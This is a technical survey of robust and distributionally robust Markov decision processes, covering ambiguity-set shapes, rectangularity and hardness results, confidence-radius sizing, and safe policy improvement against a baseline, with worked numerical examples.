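According to the 2012 journal version, the optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time under mild technical conditions. The reduction requires independence across states and a convex, compact set of means. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, ensure that the set is convex and compact in their more general version by requiring convex parameter sets and a bounded outermost set. With a finite horizon, they also assume that each state belongs to one stage, so no state is visited twice.

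Two theorems cover discounted problems. In one, the adversary can choose a new distribution at every visit to a state, and in the other it must keep the same distribution throughout. The same policies are optimal in both cases. Although the second version is called "stationary", only the distribution stays fixed, and the parameters are still drawn again at every visit.

Often a designer believes instead that the failure probability is a single unknown number, drawn once and then fixed. Yu and Xu say that problems with permanently fixed parameters are hard to solve, and neither theorem covers them. The derivation fails because the failure probabilities in successive steps are now the same random number, and the expected value of a product of dependent random numbers isn't generally the product of their means.

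For the machine, the fresh-draw calculation slightly underestimates the value of normal running. If 95% of machines have a permanent failure probability of 0.12 and the other 5% have one of 0.3, normal running is worth 0.95 × 48.08 + 0.05 × 27.03 = 47.02 on average, compared with 46.27 under fresh draws. The average is higher because the good machines last long enough to more than make up for the bad ones.

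Assuming fresh draws can also overestimate the value. Suppose a machine is broken and each repair attempt succeeds with probability q. A success earns 10 and ends the process. Let q be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let γ be 0.9. If q is redrawn before each attempt, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, and the value is 5 / (1 − 0.45) = 9.09. If q stays fixed, half of all machines can never be repaired, and the value is 5.

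Yu and Xu suggest using the fresh-draw problem as an approximation when parameters stay fixed, and they describe its value as a lower bound. It is a lower bound if the adversary picks the parameters directly, but the repair example shows that the bound can fail when the adversary picks a distribution and the parameters are drawn only once. Iyengar's lemma on static and dynamic adversaries doesn't cover this case, because it concerns an adversary that picks models, not distributions over them.

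### What policy iteration inherits

Xu and Mannor's results concern the optimal policy and the reduction, and they did not prove a policy improvement theorem for their problem. Yu and Xu compute the solution by backward induction or value iteration. But with fresh draws the reduced problem is an ordinary robust MDP, so the results on robust policy iteration apply to it directly.

In general, the set of means is compact, convex and s-rectangular. Every exact round therefore improves the policy, but the algorithm may never reach the optimum exactly. If every nested set is also a product of separate sets, one for each action, as in the machine example, then the set of means is (s,a)-rectangular and the algorithm reaches the optimum exactly.

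Suppose the owner starts with careful running, which is worth 44.93 under the worst admissible distribution. One step of normal running followed by careful running is worth 10 + 0.7839 × 44.93 = 45.22, so the algorithm switches to normal running, which is worth 46.27. One step of careful running followed by normal running is worth 46.07, which is less, so the algorithm stops.

The improvement theorem guarantees that the value under the worst admissible distribution never falls. The value in the worst single model can still fall, and here the switch lowers it from 36.84 to 27.03. To protect against a machine that is permanently as bad as the outer limits allow, an owner should apply the theorem to the original ambiguity set instead.

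### Disjoint sets, means and variances

Nested sets suit a distribution with one peak. If a machine's parts come from two suppliers, its failure probabilities may cluster around two different values, which sets nested around one centre describe badly. Yu and Xu therefore also allow disjoint sets, so that any two parameter sets in a state are either disjoint or one lies strictly inside the other. They also allow upper limits on the probability of a set, and linear constraints on expected values. With auxiliary random variables, the linear constraints can express bounds on variances or mean absolute deviations. The update in each state becomes a convex optimization problem, which can be solved in polynomial time for the usual kinds of set.

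Because only the mean of the parameters matters, this extra information helps only as far as it narrows down the mean. If the designer knows the mean of a reward, a bound on its variance changes nothing. If the mean is unknown, a bound on the average distance from some reference value helps, since it limits how far the mean can be from that value. Yu and Xu remark that an ordinary robust MDP can handle their example with constraints on the mean.

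They tested the method on a machine-replacement problem with 50 states, a discount factor of 0.8 and uncertain rewards. The machine ages by one state per step unless the owner repairs it. A repair costs about 130. Leaving the machine unrepaired costs nothing until state 50, where it costs 100 on average. In the first experiment that last cost has a normal distribution with a variance of 800. In the second it comes from a mixture of two normal distributions with means of 100 and 140. These are the averages over 10,000 runs (the numbers are small because the costs arrive after about 50 discounted steps):

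| Experiment | Method | Policy | Average discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | Nominal | never repair | −0.0018 |
| One peak | Robust | repair in state 49 | −0.0029 |
| One peak | Distributionally robust | repair in state 50 | −0.0023 |
| Two peaks | Robust | repair in state 49 | −0.0029 |
| Two peaks | Nested sets | repair in state 50 | −0.0023 |
| Two peaks | Disjoint sets | don't repair in state 50 | −0.0019 |

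In the first experiment, the nominal policy has the best average, as expected when the nominal rewards are the true means. Yu and Xu prefer the distributionally robust policy because its results vary less, but their criterion doesn't penalize variance. The robust policy repairs because the method's constraints restrict the mean only loosely. They require the inner interval to have a probability of at least 60%, which lets the adversary raise the expected cost of not repairing to about 160. Adding the estimated mean of 100 as a constraint would have produced the nominal policy.

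The robust policy's result is also odd. With the intervals that Yu and Xu describe, a repair in state 50 costs at most about 143, or 114 after one step of discounting, while a repair in state 49 can cost about 139. Even a planner who looks only at the worst case should therefore wait rather than repair in state 49, so the advantage over the robust method in this experiment is doubtful.

The second experiment gives stronger evidence for disjoint sets. Each peak has its own set, which keeps the adversary from putting too much probability on high costs. The resulting policy takes the risk of leaving the machine unrepaired, and its average cost is about a sixth lower than with nested sets.

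Yu and Xu also tested uncertain transitions, in a 4 × 21 maze that an agent has to leave as quickly as possible. Some squares are "shaky" and can send the agent back to the start. The probability of such a jump is close to 0.1 with probability 1 − λ and close to 0.2 with probability λ. This λ is a mixture weight, unrelated to the earlier trade-off.

The nominal planner ignores the jumps. The robust planner assumes a jump probability of 0.3, always to the worst square. The planner with nested sets knows that the jump probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 with probability 1 − λ, and the planner with disjoint sets also knows that it is 0.2 the rest of the time. By the reduction, each planner in effect uses a single jump probability. For λ = 0.5 the true mean is 0.15, and the four planners use:

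| Planner | Effective jump probability |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 |
| Robust | 0.3 |
| Nested sets | about 0.205 |
| Disjoint sets | about 0.155 |

Over 3,000 runs, the planner with disjoint sets had the shortest exit times for almost every λ, which is unsurprising because Yu and Xu had given it nearly the true distribution. The experiment shows how much good information about the parameters helps, but it doesn't test what happens when that information is wrong. All three robust methods took 549 to 654 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.46 seconds for the nominal planner.

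### Wasserstein sets over models

A designer may have several estimated models, such as one for each year of data, but no obvious way to turn them into nested sets. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Kroer, 2020) builds on a formulation that Yang published in 2017. The nominal distribution gives each of the N estimated models probability 1/N. The admissible distributions lie within a given Wasserstein distance of it, so the adversary may shift the estimated models as long as the average shift isn't too large. As before, draws in different states are independent, and only the set of mean models matters.

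If three yearly estimates of the machine's failure probability are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and the adversary may shift them by 0.02 on average, it can raise the mean from 0.10 to 0.12. An interval of radius 0.02 around the average estimate gives the same result. For the distances that Grand-Clément and Kroer use, the allowed shifts never move the average of the estimates by more than the radius. The adversary can also reach every model within that radius by shifting all the estimates equally, unless this would make some probability negative. Away from such boundaries, the Wasserstein problem is therefore an ordinary robust MDP with a ball around the average model, and the spread of the estimates has no effect.

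Grand-Clément and Kroer contributed a faster algorithm. Standard value iteration solves a large convex problem in each state at every step, which takes time proportional to N^3.5 · A^3.5 · S^4.5 for N models, A actions and S states. Their method takes many gradient-like steps that each need little computation, and updates the values in between. Its time grows with N · A^2.5 · S^3.5, up to a logarithmic factor in S. However, its time increases faster as the permitted error ε shrinks, growing with a power of 1/ε, while value iteration's time grows only with a power of log(1/ε). In tests on random problems, machine replacement and forest management, the method was at least twice as fast as value iteration on small instances and much faster on large ones.

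### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, credit Xu and Mannor with first proposing the distributionally robust framework for MDPs. Much of the later reinforcement learning literature, however, uses "distributionally robust" for Iyengar's model, which puts a ball around each nominal next-state distribution. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the phrase this way and treats robust MDPs as the foundation of the subject. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also starts from (s,a)-rectangular sets around a nominal model. It argues that these sets can contain transitions that would never occur in the real environment, and addresses this by building known structure into the transition probabilities rather than by putting probabilities on the models.

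In Iyengar's formulation, the uncertain object is a distribution over next states, while in Xu and Mannor's it is a distribution over models, each of which contains a next-state distribution for every state and action.

The two approaches are closely related mathematically. Xu and Mannor's method becomes an ordinary robust MDP if the designer gives it a single parameter set with probability 1, and with fresh draws their more general problem also reduces to one. But the guarantees mean different things. The figure of 36.84 for careful running holds in every model within the outer limits, while the 46.27 for normal running is an average over good and bad batches.

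## What happens when model errors are linked across states?

Suppose a stall offers tea to its first customer and coffee to its second, and each sale earns 1. A share θ of local people buy only tea, and the rest buy only coffee. The owner knows only that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The first sale succeeds with probability θ and the second with probability 1 − θ, so without discounting the expected total is θ + (1 − θ) = 1, whatever θ is.

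As with Iyengar's urn, a rectangular adversary can pick a different θ for each customer. If it picks 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, each sale succeeds with probability 0.2, and the stall's worst-case value is 0.4. A robust planner would therefore rent out the stall for a guaranteed 0.8 if it could, even though this earns 0.2 less on average than running the stall in every model that the owner thinks possible.

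Links like this are common because one unknown cause often affects many states. For example, if a robot's model has the wrong friction coefficient, the error affects the model's predictions at every step.

### The step that fails

The rectangular calculation is at least safe, because the fixed point of T_π is never above the policy's true worst-case value. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows this for any compact ambiguity set. T_π minimizes separately in each state, so it gives the same result for a linked set as for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. For the stall, 0.4 is a valid lower bound on the true value of 1.

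The bound is exact only if a single model attains the minimum in every state. Grand-Clément calls this property attainability, and rectangularity guarantees it. In the stall, the minimum for the first customer occurs at θ = 0.2 and the minimum for the second at θ = 0.8, so no single model attains both.

The proof of monotone improvement relies on the equality T_π V^π = V^π, which now fails. The true worst-case value of selling is 1 from the first customer on and 0.2 from the second customer on. Applying T_π to these values gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for the first customer instead of 1. The proof still works with the fixed point of T_π in place of V^π, but it then shows only that this lower bound on the true worst-case value never falls. If robust policy iteration starts with selling, it compares 0.4 with 0.8, switches to renting and stops. The lower bound doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, but the true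 worst-case value drops from 1 to 0.8.

With linked errors, there may not even be one policy that is best from every start. In a simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, a one-step process starts in X or Y. Starting in X earns 1 − p in expectation. In Y, the agent can take a safe 0 or a gamble that wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise. The same unknown p, anywhere from 0 to 1, applies in both states. An agent that is certain to start in Y should play safe. But if both starts are equally likely, the agent should gamble half the time in Y, because its expected reward is then

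½ · (1 − p) + ½ · ½ · (2p − 1) = ¼

for every p, while always playing safe guarantees only 0. The gamble does well exactly when X does badly, so it works as insurance, but only for an agent that might have started in X.

### Memory and computing time

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that without rectangularity the best policy may need memory, and that even evaluating a given policy can be NP-hard.

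With linked errors, memory can raise the worst-case value even if the uncertainty set is convex. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the next state is X with the same unknown probability p and Y otherwise, whatever the current state or action. At each step the agent bets on whether the process will stay in its current state or move. A correct bet on staying pays 0, a correct bet on moving pays 1, and a wrong bet loses 1. The process starts in X, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best stationary policy bets on staying with probability 2/3. Its expected reward is −1/3 per step for every p, for a discounted total of −3.33. An agent with memory can follow this policy for two steps, then always bet that the next state will be the one it reached after the first step. Its worst case is p = 1/2, where its expected discounted total is −2.66.

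The hardness proof, which Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors, turns a puzzle about round trips into a policy evaluation problem. A traveller starts at home and moves at random along one-way roads between n towns, earning 1 on each visit home and 0 elsewhere. The agent makes no decisions. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must sum to 1, and so must those of the roads into it, which links the towns to each other. The set of allowed probabilities is convex.

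Under this condition, the traveller spends equal time, in the long run, in every town reachable from home. The average time between visits home is therefore at most n steps. The discounted reward is lowest, at 1/(1 − γⁿ), when the traveller comes home exactly every n steps, because any variation in the return time raises it. The adversary can achieve this minimum only if the map has a round trip that visits every town once. Finding out whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so computing the worst-case value is at least as hard. If the adversary could set the roads out of each town independently, it would face an ordinary MDP, which is easy to solve.

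Some linked sets are easier. If all the errors come from one shared parameter, as in the stall, one can evaluate a policy on a fine grid of parameter values, each of which gives an ordinary MDP. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Limiting the number of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu assumed that the nominal model is right most of the time. In their "lightning does not strike twice" model, the adversary may depart from the nominal probabilities at most k times in a run. If the planner adds the number j of remaining deviations to the state, dynamic programming works again:

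V(s, j) = max over a of the smaller of
- the nominal expectation of r + γV(s′, j)
- the worst expectation of r + γV(s′, j − 1)

When j is 0, only the nominal expectation applies.

In the earlier machine example, a working machine is worth 52.63 with no deviations left, 48.28 with one, 46.10 with two and 44.34 with three. The value falls towards the rectangular value of 36.84 as the limit on deviations rises. With one deviation left, the owner runs the machine carefully and the adversary never uses its deviation. If it did, the owner could safely switch to normal running afterwards, and the machine would be worth 7 + 0.81 × 52.63 = 49.63, more than 48.28.

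This works only if the owner notices the deviation, which requires seeing the failure probability itself and not just whether the machine broke. Grand-Clément points out that the agent in a robust MDP normally doesn't have this information. Without it, always running the machine carefully guarantees 46.10 against one deviation, not 48.28.

Later work by the same three researchers extends the idea to k-rectangular sets. When the agent sees the adversary's choices in some states, it may be able to rule out some choices in the others. A set is k-rectangular if, for every group of states, at most k different sets of remaining choices can arise this way. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because choices in one state don't restrict those in another. A limit of K deviations gives k = K + 1. The planner adds the current set of remaining choices to the state, which makes the problem rectangular again,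 with at most k times as many states.

If θ can only be 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, the stall has k = 8, because there is one set of possibilities for each known value of θ and one for when the agent has seen nothing yet. The calculation then gives the correct value of 1. If θ can be any number between 0.2 and 0.8, no finite k is large enough.

The method needs the same unusual information as the original model, and it assumes a finite horizon in which the process visits each state at most once. Grand-Clément finds it unclear how to extend the method to an infinite horizon. The number k can also grow very large, reaching as high as 1,023 when the ambiguity set is a union of ten s-rectangular sets, because the choices seen so far may be consistent with any nonempty subset of the ten.

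Counting deviations alone doesn't solve the stall's problem. With a nominal θ of 0.5 and one deviation allowed, the stall is worth 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. But any true θ other than 0.5 changes the probabilities for both customers, so the set excludes nearly every model it should contain. Allowing two deviations includes them all, but the value falls back to 0.4.

### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, build the link into the transition probabilities:

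P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i u_i(s, a) · w_i(s′)

Each factor w_i is an unknown distribution over next states, and the weights u_i(s, a) are known. The adversary picks each factor from a separate set, independently of the others, but one factor can affect many states. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, that value iteration finds it efficiently, and that the optimal value is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits first.

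Their proof assumes that rewards don't depend on the next state. The adversary can then do harm only through future values, and the harm done by factor i depends on

Σ_s′ w_i(s′) · V(s′)

This sum doesn't depend on the current state or action, so the factor that is worst for one state is worst for all of them. A single model therefore attains every minimum, as the theory requires. One can also treat each factor as an extra state. The process first moves to factor i with the known probability u_i(s, a), and then to a next state according to w_i. All the uncertainty is now in the extra states, and each has its own uncertainty set, so the enlarged problem is (s,a)-rectangular and every round of robust policy iteration once again improves the policy.

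The stall is an example of what the assumption about rewards excludes. It has only one factor, the distribution of customer types, but its rewards depend on which type turns up, because a tea drinker is good for the first sale and bad for the second. In an ordinary MDP, one can avoid such rewards by adding states, such as a "tea drinker came first" state with a reward of 1. Here, adding states would give the two customers separate next states and separate distributions. Those distributions would be linked, so the factors would no longer be independent.

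Grand-Clément proves that when rewards depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. The factor determines both where the process is now and where it goes next, so the expected reward multiplies together probabilities that the adversary chooses. Minimizing such an expression can be as hard as finding the largest group of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other.

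### Why dynamic programming needs rectangularity

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang asked whether any other kind of linked set could avoid these restrictions. They require the robust Bellman equation to give the correct worst-case value of every stationary policy, for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a compact convex set meets this requirement only if it is s-rectangular. If the equation takes a separate minimum for each action, the set must be (s,a)-rectangular. (For sets that aren't convex, the result applies to the set together with all mixtures of its members.)

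The proof sets γ to 0 and lets the policy choose every action with equal probability. The worst-case value of a state is then the minimum of a linear function of that state's transition probabilities. Since the rewards are unrestricted, this can be any linear function, and a different one in each state. The Bellman equation is correct only if one model attains all these minima at once. In that case, the minimum of the sum of these functions over all states equals the sum of their separate minima, which is also the minimum of the sum over the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original set. Two compact convex sets with the same minimum for every linear function are equal, so the original set must already be s-rectangular.

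Grand-Clément's 2026 notes contain a related result for compact convex sets with at least two states and two actions. If, for all rewards and discount factors, some policy is optimal from every starting distribution, the set must again be s-rectangular. The gamble in state Y was an example of what goes wrong when the set is not s-rectangular.

If rewards can't depend on the next state, the proof fails because transition probabilities have no effect when γ = 0. Exceptions such as the factor model are therefore possible. Grand-Clément and colleagues found several more, including one in which the weights u_i may vary as well as the factors. However, a policy has the same worst-case value over any of these sets as over the smallest rectangular set containing that set. A revised version of the paper, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, concludes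 that such sets may describe the uncertainty better but don't change the assessment of any policy.

In experiments by Goyal and Grand-Clement, a factor-based policy had a better worst case and a better nominal value than a policy computed from an s-rectangular set, and they concluded that the factor model is less conservative. The link between states can't have caused this advantage, because removing it leaves every worst-case value unchanged. The s-rectangular set must have contained other models that the factor model excludes even when the link is removed.

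The theorem rules out only dynamic programming for non-rectangular sets. The first version of the paper called rectangular sets the only "tractable" ones, but the revised version calls them the only ones compatible with dynamic programming and states that other methods may solve problems with other sets.

### Who moves first, and how often

*Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) compares the static problem, where nature must keep to one model, with a game where nature chooses again from the ambiguity set in each state the process reaches. Dynamic programming solves the game for any closed ambiguity set, because nature can combine different models across states and the links between states don't constrain its choices. The stall is worth 1 in the static problem and 0.4 in the game. A designer who applies the robust Bellman equation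 to a linked set therefore solves the game, even if they meant to solve the static problem.

The order of moves can matter within a single step. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, and action B does the reverse. If the agent commits first, it can guarantee an expected reward of ½ by tossing a coin to choose its action. If nature commits first, the agent knows which action is better and gets 1. The order no longer matters if nature may also choose mixtures of the two models, since it would then pick the even mixture, which limits the agent to ½.

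Li and Shapiro show that the order of moves does not matter if, in every state, one model is worst for every way of randomizing over the actions. This condition holds for (s,a)-rectangular sets. The order also does not matter if the set is convex, by the classical minimax theorem.

In the static problem with linked errors, the order of moves can matter even when the uncertainty set is convex. In the betting example, p can be any number in the convex set from 0 to 1. If nature announced p first, it would choose 2/3, and the agent could earn −1.33. If the agent commits first to a stationary policy, it can guarantee only −3.33. The revised paper by Grand-Clément and colleagues connects this gap to the need for memory by showing that some stationary policy is optimal whenever the order of moves makes no difference.

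### Algorithms for linked sets

Recent algorithms for uncertainty sets that link errors across states do not use a Bellman equation for the whole problem, and their guarantees are weaker than those of robust policy iteration for rectangular sets.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies uncertainty sets that put a single L_p limit on the total error over all states and actions. Each way of dividing the allowed error among state-action pairs gives an (s,a)-rectangular set, so the linked set is a union of infinitely many rectangular ones. A policy's worst-case value is therefore the lowest of its worst-case values over these rectangular sets. The paper uses this structure to derive a dual problem and algorithms for evaluating a policy, which outperform brute-force search in its tests. The general hardness result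 does not apply to these sets because their shape is simple. However, the algorithms only evaluate a given policy and do not find the best one.

A total budget also does not restrict the direction of errors. In the stall, θ = 0.2 lowers one success probability by 0.3 from its nominal value of 0.5 and raises the other by the same amount. Any budget that allows this also allows the adversary to lower both by 0.3, so the stall is worth at most 0.4 again. A budget helps when large errors are unlikely to occur in every state at once, but not when errors in different states cancel out.

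*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) allows more general uncertainty sets. One of its algorithms adds random noise to the search for the worst model and finds the true worst-case value, but slowly. A faster gradient method approximates that value, with an error that grows as the set becomes less rectangular.

An agent that can learn the model does better if its score is the average reward per step, because the effect of losses during learning vanishes over a long enough run. In the betting example, an agent can estimate p from the states it sees and bet accordingly. Its long-run average is then at least −1/9 per step for every p, the same as if it had known p in advance, while the best stationary policy guarantees only −1/3. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies linked sets under this criterion. It also studies what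 optimal policies earn in the meantime, which matters in practice because the long-run average ignores any finite stretch of losses, including those the agent suffers while learning.

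## Does a better worst case mean a better policy in the real environment?

Robust policy iteration comes with two guarantees, and it is easy to read a third into them:

- The policy's worst-case value never falls from one round to the next. This is the improvement theorem.
- The worst-case value is a lower bound on what the policy earns in the real environment, provided that the true model lies in the ambiguity set. This holds because the minimum over a set is never above the value at any of its members.
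- What the policy earns in the real environment never falls from one round to the next. This is false in general.

In the machine example, the algorithm switches from normal to careful running, which raises the worst-case value from 27.03 to 36.84. If the nominal model is true, the switch lowers the real value from 52.63 to 48.28. If normal running really fails with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the switch raises the real value from 35.71 to 48.28. The algorithm switches in both cases, because its calculations use only the ambiguity set.

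The new policy earns at least its own worst-case value, which is no lower than the old policy's, so switching cannot reduce real earnings below the old worst case. But an owner whose machine now earns 52.63 could still lose up to 15.79 by switching, because the new policy's worst-case value is 36.84.

### Making the set large enough

The floor is guaranteed to hold if the set contains the true model, so the usual approach is to choose a radius large enough for the amount of data. Iyengar sizes relative-entropy sets with a limit theorem from statistics. Suppose the record contains n transitions from a given state and action, and let p̂ be the observed frequencies of the next states. If p is the true distribution and S the number of states, then for large n the quantity 2n · KL(p‖p̂) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. To contain p with probability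 ω, the set therefore needs the radius

t = (ω-quantile of that chi-squared distribution) / 2n

With 10 states, 1,000 samples and ω = 95%, the quantile is 16.92 and t is 0.0085.

The approximation can fail when some transitions are rare. A transition with a true probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 samples. Its estimated probability is then zero, so the set excludes the true model no matter how large its radius is.

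(Anyone who replaces the relative entropy with Iyengar's quadratic approximation, Σ(p − p̂)²/p̂, should also double t. For small errors the quadratic measure is about twice the relative entropy, so with the same t and 10 states, a set meant to contain the truth 95% of the time does so only about 51% of the time.)

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use an L1 bound that holds for any sample size. It starts from this inequality:

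probability that Σ|p − p̂| ≥ ε is at most 2^S · exp(−nε²/2)

The factor 2^S appears because the L1 distance is twice the largest error in the estimated probability of any group of states, and there are 2^S groups. With A actions there are S·A distributions to cover. If each set misses its true distribution with probability at most δ/(S·A), the chance that any of them misses is at most δ. Solving for ε gives

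radius = √( (2/n) · ln( S · A · 2^S / δ ) )

With 10 states, 4 actions, 1,000 samples per state-action pair and 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(40 × 1,024 / 0.05) = 13.62, and the radius is √(0.002 × 13.62) = 0.165.

The correction for covering all pairs at once is important, but it raises the radius only from 0.141 to 0.165. Without it, if 40 sets each had exactly 95% coverage and their errors were independent, all 40 would contain the truth only 13% of the time. The radius grows more with the number of states, reaching 0.396 with 100 states and the same number of samples per pair. Halving the radius takes four times as many samples.

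A radius of 0.165 lets the adversary move 0.0825 of probability from the best next state to the worst one at every step. With γ = 0.9, these losses can add up to about 74% of the difference between the highest and lowest state values. So even with 40,000 samples for a ten-state problem, the worst-case return can be far below the policy's actual return.

### Why the set can be smaller

An ambiguity set can give a valid lower bound without containing the true model. Let V̂ be a policy's worst-case value over an ambiguity set. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, show that V̂ is a lower bound on the policy's true value if, in each state, the worst-case expectation of V̂ over the next states is no higher than its true expectation. The set therefore only needs to contain, for each state, a distribution that is at least as bad for V̂ as the true one. Under this condition,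 one step in the true model followed by V̂ is worth at least V̂, and the rest of the proof is the same as for the improvement theorem.

A confidence region does much more than this, because it guards against errors in the expectation of every possible value function at once. For a single value function fixed before collecting the data, with 10 states and 95% confidence over all 40 pairs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, requires an allowance of only 0.058 times the range of values. The L1 ball requires 0.0825 times the range. With 100 states, the allowances are 0.067 and 0.198.

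V̂ comes from the same data as the estimate, so nobody can fix it in advance. Petrik and Russell avoid this difficulty with Bayesian statistics, using the data to update a prior distribution over models. Given the data, V̂ is a fixed list of numbers and only the true model is random, so a bound for one value function is enough.

They propose two kinds of set. The simpler one draws many models from the updated distribution and takes the smallest L1 ball around the mean that contains all but a fraction δ/(S·A) of them. It is still a confidence region, but prior knowledge can make it smaller. The other method, called RSVF, fits the set to the value function:

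1. Guess a value function.
2. Build the smallest L1 ball that gives a safe bound for every value function on the list so far.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls.
4. Stop if the bound is also safe for the resulting value function. Otherwise add that function to the list and return to step 2.

RSVF may never stop, in which case the user can fall back on the simpler Bayesian sets for the states and actions that still fail the test.

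In a test with a single decision and five possible next states, the allowed rate of false lower bounds was 5%. The usual L1 sets and the simpler Bayesian sets both had a rate of 0%, so they were larger than necessary, while RSVF had the intended 5%. On two complete decision problems, RSVF again gave the tightest bounds of the safe methods, but its error rate was 0%, so its sets were also too large. Petrik and Russell drew the true model from the prior in the single-decision test, so that test doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

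### What robustness costs in the nominal model

Iyengar concedes that if the transition probabilities are known, the ordinary optimal policy is better than the robust one. To see how much performance is lost by using the robust policy, he tried both on optimal stopping problems. In these problems, the state moves at random, whatever the agent does, and at each step the agent either stops and collects a reward or continues and takes a penalty. He generated random chains with 100 or 200 states, estimated their transition probabilities from one long simulated path, and computed stopping rules for confidence levels from 5% to 95%.

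At 95%, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy in the nominal chain, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states, which would let the robust policy keep most of the ordinary policy's average performance.

He did not report how either policy did in the chain that had generated the data. With 100 states, the simulated path had a million steps, or about 10,000 per state, so the nominal chain was probably close to the true one. The 15% loss is therefore probably a fair estimate of what the robust policy would have lost in reality, while the 2.5-fold gain would have appeared only if the true chain had been one of the worst in the set. A ratio of worst-case values can also look impressive simply because the ordinary policy's worst case is close to zero. For the machine, careful running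 costs 8% in the nominal model and has 1.36 times the worst-case value. (Xu and Mannor's trade-off curve avoids ratios by showing both values in the same units.)

Iyengar built a separate set for each row of the transition matrix, without a joint correction, so the confidence level for the whole matrix can be much lower than for each row. If each of 100 sets independently had exactly a 95% chance of containing its true row, all 100 would do so only 0.6% of the time.

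(The formula printed for the ordinary policy's worst case takes a maximum over stopping and continuing at each step. Taken literally, it would compute the robust policy's value, and the ratio would always be 1, so this is presumably a misprint.)

### Never doing worse than the current policy

Someone who already has a policy that works may care less about the worst case than about not making things worse. Petrik and colleagues therefore maximize the worst-case gain over the existing policy, or baseline, π_B:

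max over policies π of ( min over models P in the ambiguity set of [ V(π, P) − V(π_B, P) ] )

The best score cannot be negative because the baseline scores 0. So if the true model lies in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline in the real environment, which robust policy iteration does not guarantee.

The more obvious test is to accept a new policy only if its worst-case value exceeds the baseline's best-case value. That test is too strict, because it compares the two policies in different models. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, a process passes through a well-understood state and then a badly understood one. The baseline makes a mistake in the well-understood state that costs it 1. Both policies take the same action in the other state, whose outcome depends on the model:

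| Policy | Value in the good model | Value in the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |

The new policy is better by 1 in both models. But the strict test compares −9 with 10 and rejects it.

For the machine, maximizing the worst-case gain favours whatever the owner is already doing. If the owner runs the machine normally, switching to careful running could lower the value from 100 to 36.84, because the set includes a model in which normal running never fails and careful running fails with probability 0.10. If the owner runs it carefully, switching to normal running could lower the value from 70 to 27.03. Mixing the two actions at random doesn't help, so the owner should keep the current policy in both cases. Under the ordinary max–min rule, the owner should run the machine carefully whatever the current policy is.

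This criterion is NP-hard to optimize, even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, because the adversary must choose a single model that makes the new policy do badly and the baseline do well. If both policies take the same action in a state, raising the value of what follows raises both returns. Which return rises more depends on how often each policy reaches that state, and so on the adversary's choices in other states. The minimization therefore no longer splits into a separate problem for each state. Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard, by encoding logical satisfiability problems in it.

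The best policy may also have to randomize. In another of their examples, a coin toss between two actions guarantees a gain of ½ over the baseline, while neither action alone guarantees any gain.

The problem becomes easy if the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline's value is then the same in every model, so maximizing the worst-case gain means solving an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues assume this as an approximation, arguing that the data usually come from running the baseline and so cover its actions well. In their tests on a model of website customers and on buying and selling stored energy, the approximation improved on the baseline more than the other methods did when data were scarce. A policy computed from the nominal model could be much worse than the baseline.

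In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) object that if the baseline sometimes tries every action, the approximation assumes there are no errors anywhere, which amounts to trusting the nominal model completely.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues instead propose SPIBB, which avoids the hard minimization. The user chooses a minimum number of samples N. If an action has fewer than N samples in some state, the new policy takes it there with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest value in the nominal model. Suppose the baseline takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only C has too few samples. The new policy still takes C with probability 0.2 and takes the higher-valued of A and B with probability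 0.8. Ordinary policy iteration finds the best policy under this restriction.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true value is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4 · V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2 · S · A · 2^S / δ ) ) − (gain over the baseline in the nominal model)

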